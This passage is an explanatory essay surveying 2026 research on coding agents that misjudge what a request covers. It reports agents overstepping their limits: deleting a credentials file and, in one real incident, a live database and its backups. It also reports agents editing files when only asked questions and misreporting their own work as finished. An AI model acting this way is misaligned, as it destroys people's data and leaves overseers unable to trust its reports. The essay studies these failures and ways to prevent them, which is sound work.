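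These are old models, and current ones follow a plainly stated rule far more reliably. But the agents that copied security flaws had been through this kind of training as well. An instruction to match the style of the existing code widened the gap between secure and flawed surroundings to between 39 and 55 points. Telling the agents to be careful, or reminding them about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. No instruction closed it. (Agents can also misread the instruction itself, which is a separate problem.)

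### When the mistake is deliberate

A model that corrected everything odd would fail in a different way. Web browsers tell a site which page a visitor came from in a field called "Referer". The correct spelling is "referrer", but the misspelling got into the standard, and programs now have to use it. Programmers who type "Referer" therefore intend the misspelling, and a model that corrected it could break their programs.

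People also ask for mistakes, for instance in a spelling exercise or a letter written as if by a six-year-old. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested whether models could follow requests that go against their training, including requests for deliberate flaws in a text. OpenAI's o3 scored 88.4% on those requests in English and GPT-5 scored 83.7%, but GPT-4.1 scored 45.0% and the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct only 14.0%. The researchers blame training on answers that are always correct and neatly laid out. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better, and a reasoning version of the small Qwen model scored 47.3%.

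Those requests at least made it explicit that the flaws were wanted. Usually a model has to infer whether errors are intended, and their consistency is one clue. Tong and colleagues gave a model addition problems with the correct answers but the wrong sign. When every example used ×, the model's answers became stable as the number of examples increased, as if it had learned that × meant "plus" here. When the sign changed at random between ×, / and −, its answers were still unstable after dozens of examples. A person would probably make the same distinction, taking the consistent × for someone's private notation and the random signs for carelessness.

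But a model can't use consistency to tell a house style from a repeated mistake, however many examples it sees. The flawed projects were consistent too. Sun and colleagues found that telling agents to be careful about existing code made them copy less of everything. In the web applications, these agents gained less from secure neighbouring code and lost less from flawed code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them trust the surrounding code less without helping them judge which parts to trust.

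It helps more to ask what an oddity in the code does than how often it appears. A missing size check lets an attacker crash the program, which no ordinary programmer wants, even if many files lack the check. An unusual naming convention does no harm, but changing it in one place may cause some. An agent can often find out which kind of oddity it has found by sending the program too much data or searching for other files that use the odd name.

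The size of the correction matters too. Stoica and Rebedea (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected about 3,000 contest submissions and compared people's own fixes to the buggy ones with fixes by three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.1. The models tended to change more lines than necessary and sometimes wrote a completely new solution. They also solved more problems when they started from scratch than when they patched a faulty attempt, so rewriting may be the better way to get a working program. But a person's intention includes their method as well as their goal, and someone who is learning to program or has to maintain the code may want their own method to work.

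In the bank example, the purpose is clear and one character is wrong, so the model should correct the sign and mention the change. If other files rely on a misspelt name, the model should keep the spelling and ask whether the programmer wants to change it everywhere.

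## Coding agents that misjudge what a request covers

People rarely spell out everything a request covers, so a coding agent has to work out the rest. A request is underspecified if it fits several courses of action even when read in context. For example, "Tidy up this folder" is underspecified because people disagree about what counts as rubbish. The text an agent is given may not reflect what the person wants, as when a language model copies bugs from the person's code.

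In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a folder of five files and an informal request to clean it. Two of the files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running Sonnet 4.6. Three of the four agents in the example destroyed the credentials. A test that only checked whether the rubbish was gone would have counted these runs as successes.

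The agents correctly identified the person's goal, which is what inverse planning tries to infer. The person wanted a tidier folder and got one, but the agents misjudged how much the request covered.

Similar mistakes have happened outside tests. In 2026, an agent working for the company PocketOS was supposed to change only a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out. It instead deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

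### Taking away the statement of scope

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, identical except that only one stated what the agent had permission to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models, and counted a run as overreach if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, without explicit or implied permission.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it |
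|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, the agent went from overreaching on none of the 76 tasks to overreaching on 13. It could stay within written limits, but it did not reliably infer them from the request and the files. Qu and colleagues conclude that a test that lists the limits measures how well an agent reads them, and may miss the mistakes it would make with an ordinary request.

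The statement may also have worked partly as a warning, since an agent that reads about permission might become more careful in general, whatever the statement covers. Comparing the statement with a vague reminder to be careful would help separate the two effects.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers picked these 76 tasks by hand. In a wider set of 500 tasks that also varied the wording, files and possible mistakes, the statement made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points with GLM-4.6. When they repeated part of the smaller experiment with MiniMax-M2.7, overreach without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

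In the wider set, the software around the model mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing. Across the models they shared, OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks and Claude Code about 70%, so the overreach doesn't seem to have been necessary for getting the work done. (The OpenHands overreach figures leave out runs that timed out.)

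### What developers objected to

Tests like these can't show how often these mistakes happen in ordinary work, or which kinds are common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects, using records that developers had made public.

The researchers couldn't directly observe what each developer wanted, so they counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. It had to support every episode with quotations. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of the episodes because the quotations didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

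The table shows what went wrong. An episode can belong to more than one row.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.33% | Marked tasks as done without the required approval |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built an endlessly scrolling page instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Announced that a feature worked when it didn't |
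| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Broke something that had worked before |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.56% | Blamed stored temporary data for a fault in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Changed code when asked to discuss it |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | Used the wrong file path |

Misunderstanding and disobedience need different remedies. In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the request left out something important. The developer who asked for "pagination", for instance, didn't say what kind, and endless scrolling was a plausible guess. A fuller request or a question from the agent could have prevented that mistake. But these episodes make up only about 12% of the total.

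When an agent breaks a stated constraint, the developer has already given it the information it needed. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column contain empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of the broken constraints to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Another 4.91% came from the agent following its usual practice instead of the instruction, such as adding safety checks to a script that the developer wanted kept short.

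"Disobedience" may still be too strong a word, because the category for not following a clear instruction is partly a catch-all for cases that no other explanation fits. Some of those failures may be closer to slips, in which an agent loses track of a rule it otherwise follows. Causes were also hard to judge from the conversations. In a sample of 100 episodes, two researchers agreed on the cause 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause for 26.85% of all episodes.

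The balance also depended on how people worked. Broken constraints appeared in 32% of episodes in code editors, where people typically supervise each step, and 49% of episodes on the command line, where they tend to delegate larger jobs. Gaps in the request caused 18% of the editor episodes and 11% of the command-line ones.

In 90.50% of episodes, the agent's mistake only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, and the damage was hard to reverse in just 11 episodes. But developers often limited the damage by objecting, which they can't do if they leave an agent running overnight. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and only 2.99% ended with the agent correcting itself unprompted.

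Relying on objections misses cases where a developer quietly fixes the code or gives up. Small coding errors are probably easier to fix quietly than broken constraints, which would make broken constraints look more common relative to bugs than they are. The figures are also shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents misread 27% of requests.

An objection can also reflect a change of mind. Tang and colleagues note that developers often refine a request or change direction once they see what the agent has produced. Someone may have had no view about pagination until they saw an endless page. In that case, the agent didn't misread an intention, because the person hadn't formed one yet.

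Objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were about broken constraints and inaccurate reports. Agents therefore seem to have improved faster at writing code than at following the developer's rules.

### Guessing which one

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that systematically varied the gaps in a request. Its 69 tasks came from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, and included deleting old branches of code and restarting a service. Each task had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly the request stated the action, how clearly it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in every version.

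The agents ran without anyone approving their steps. They crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent and model. They changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. Including the many runs where they took no action, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%.

The next table shows how often an agent that acted did the right thing and nothing more.

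| What varied | Clearest request or least damage | Vaguest request or most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to change | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What action to take | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How much damage a mistake could do | 42.4% | 43.0% |

An agent can often recover from a vague verb if only one object fits. If someone asks it to remove "the old one" and there are four old ones, it has to guess or ask. The 8.6% is therefore low partly by design, because the requests didn't contain the answer. Agents still acted in about 60% of those runs, which is a more telling result.

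The possible damage also made almost no difference to whether the agents acted, although they did respond to some of the gaps in a request. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and 64.0% when it could have spread through a shared or live system. People usually take more care when a mistake could do more damage.

Ji and colleagues used fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and simplified copies of real systems. The models also had fewer clues than a working engineer would have about which branch or server a colleague meant. The rates are therefore not a good estimate of how often current agents cause accidents, but they show what can happen when nobody approves each step.

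### A question that was only a question

It can also be unclear whether a message is asking for a change. "Can you make this faster?" usually means "please make this faster", while "Why is this slow?" may be a plain question from someone who hasn't decided what to do.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off partway. Another language model then played the developer and sent only "how" and "why" questions, with no requests for changes. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

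In one continuation, the simulated developer asked Kimi K3 why it had let a program continue silently after a failure. The model agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files. In another, the developer asked how feasible an idea was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it had already built it. Tang and colleagues noticed the same pattern with real developers.

The researchers counted any edit, even if it changed only comments or documents and not how the program worked. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three because the models had made only such edits. The count would be lower if it excluded them, but a developer who asked a question might not want rewritten documents either.

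Agents also make unrequested changes when the instruction is direct. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to fill in a function's missing code while leaving its written description alone. OpenHands running GPT-5 altered the description in 59% of cases, whereas Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2%. A difference that large suggests ambiguity in the request is not the main cause.

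### Ask, guess or keep a way back

When a request is unclear, an agent can ask, infer the answer from context, take a step that is easy to undo, or state its assumption so the person can correct it. The best choice depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 5% chance that an old-looking file matters, and that replacing its contents would take the person five hours. Assume also that answering a question takes two minutes, reading a note takes one minute, and restoring a file from a holding folder takes five minutes.

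| What the agent does | Expected cost to the person |
|---|---|
| Deletes the file | 0.05 × 300 = 15 minutes |
| Asks first | 2 minutes |
| Moves it to a holding folder and leaves a note | 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 minutes |

Deleting the file is the worst choice even though the agent's guess is right 95% of the time. If the file took only ten minutes to replace, deleting it would waste half a minute on average and would be the best choice. If the person is away and a question would hold up their work for an hour, asking is worse than deleting, but moving the file to the holding folder is still best. Reversible steps are therefore most useful when the person is hard to reach.

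Reversible steps don't suit every task. An agent can't take back an email, and moving a file is itself a change that the person may not have asked for. Someone who wanted old credentials removed for security would still be at risk if the agent only moved them to another folder.

An agent can note its assumptions and keep working, but the note must come before any step that is hard to undo. The note must also be accurate, and agents misreported their work in more than a fifth of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found.

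Using context takes no effort from the person, and it often settles what they intended. Programmers commonly keep credentials in files called `.env`, so the name `.env.old` strongly suggested that the file held credentials. However, opening it to check could itself be overreach under Qu and colleagues' definition, which covers reading sensitive files without permission. An agent that recognised the name could have left the file alone.

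### Tests of clarifying questions

Asking the user is the approach that has been tested most directly. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could normally complete and removed one or two details, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. They then let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows results on 100 tasks that required various software tools. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

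| Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved without a user to ask | Solved with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

These models had solved between 87% and 100% of the tasks with the full instructions, so asking recovered much but not all of the loss. The gain in everyday work is probably smaller, because the researchers chose half of these tasks from ones that agents had consistently failed without the missing detail. When the missing detail was background knowledge, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the tasks without asking, and having a user available did not raise that rate.

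On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's initial guesses were better, but it asked questions in only 11% of runs and its success rate stayed at 79%.

Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a real error. The model asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. Being able to ask raised the share of steps it completed by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. With the busy user, the model got about two thirds of the benefit from fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that it could partly tell which questions mattered.

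A vague phrase such as "the file" could mislead an agent more than leaving out the detail completely, because the agent would confidently pick a file, whereas a missing detail is easier to notice.

A question also helps only if the answer is good and the model uses it well. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026), small open models tried to work out a simulated person's full list of goals from a partial list and the plan the person expected, which rested on false beliefs about the starting situation. With one prompt wording, asking questions raised Gemma 4's share of completely correct lists from 13% to 42% in a block-stacking task. In a planetary rover task, however, Qwen3.5's share fell from 52% to 37%.

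The simulated person sometimes gave wrong answers. After asking questions, both models also more often added goals that the person didn't have. None of the models asked anything until the researchers told them to, though the original prompt had required an answer, which gave them little encouragement to ask.

The software a coding agent runs in can make it more likely to ask the user a question. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software, but in only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex has a built-in way to ask the user questions.

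Asking too many questions can defeat the purpose, though. Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic figures cited by Ji and colleagues. Perhaps most of those requests are reasonable, but someone who has clicked "yes" fifty times may click it again out of habit, and that approval is then weak evidence of what they intended.

### The rules that developers publish

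OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to read a request. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation. Instructions are usually the clearest evidence of what people value, but not the only evidence.

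Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on context, which covers how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what someone wants. An updated chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, application developers work within them, and users direct the model within both. Models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which the agents in the DevOps experiment failed to do.

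The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes what a person is asking for now from their deeper goals and the unstated standards they would expect an answer to meet. Claude should interpret the immediate request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them.

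Both companies therefore want models to look beyond the wording, but with limits on how far they act on what they find. OpenAI's announcement focuses more on who has the authority to set those limits. Anthropic's constitution gives more direct advice about when to ask and when to guess. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer would waste time, it should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

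Rules this general leave the hard cases to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict. The tidy-up request is easy under either company's rules, since losing the only copy of the credentials is much worse than keeping one unwanted file. A harder case would be an old file of test results that take a day to reproduce, in a folder whose owner has complained twice about being asked too many questions.
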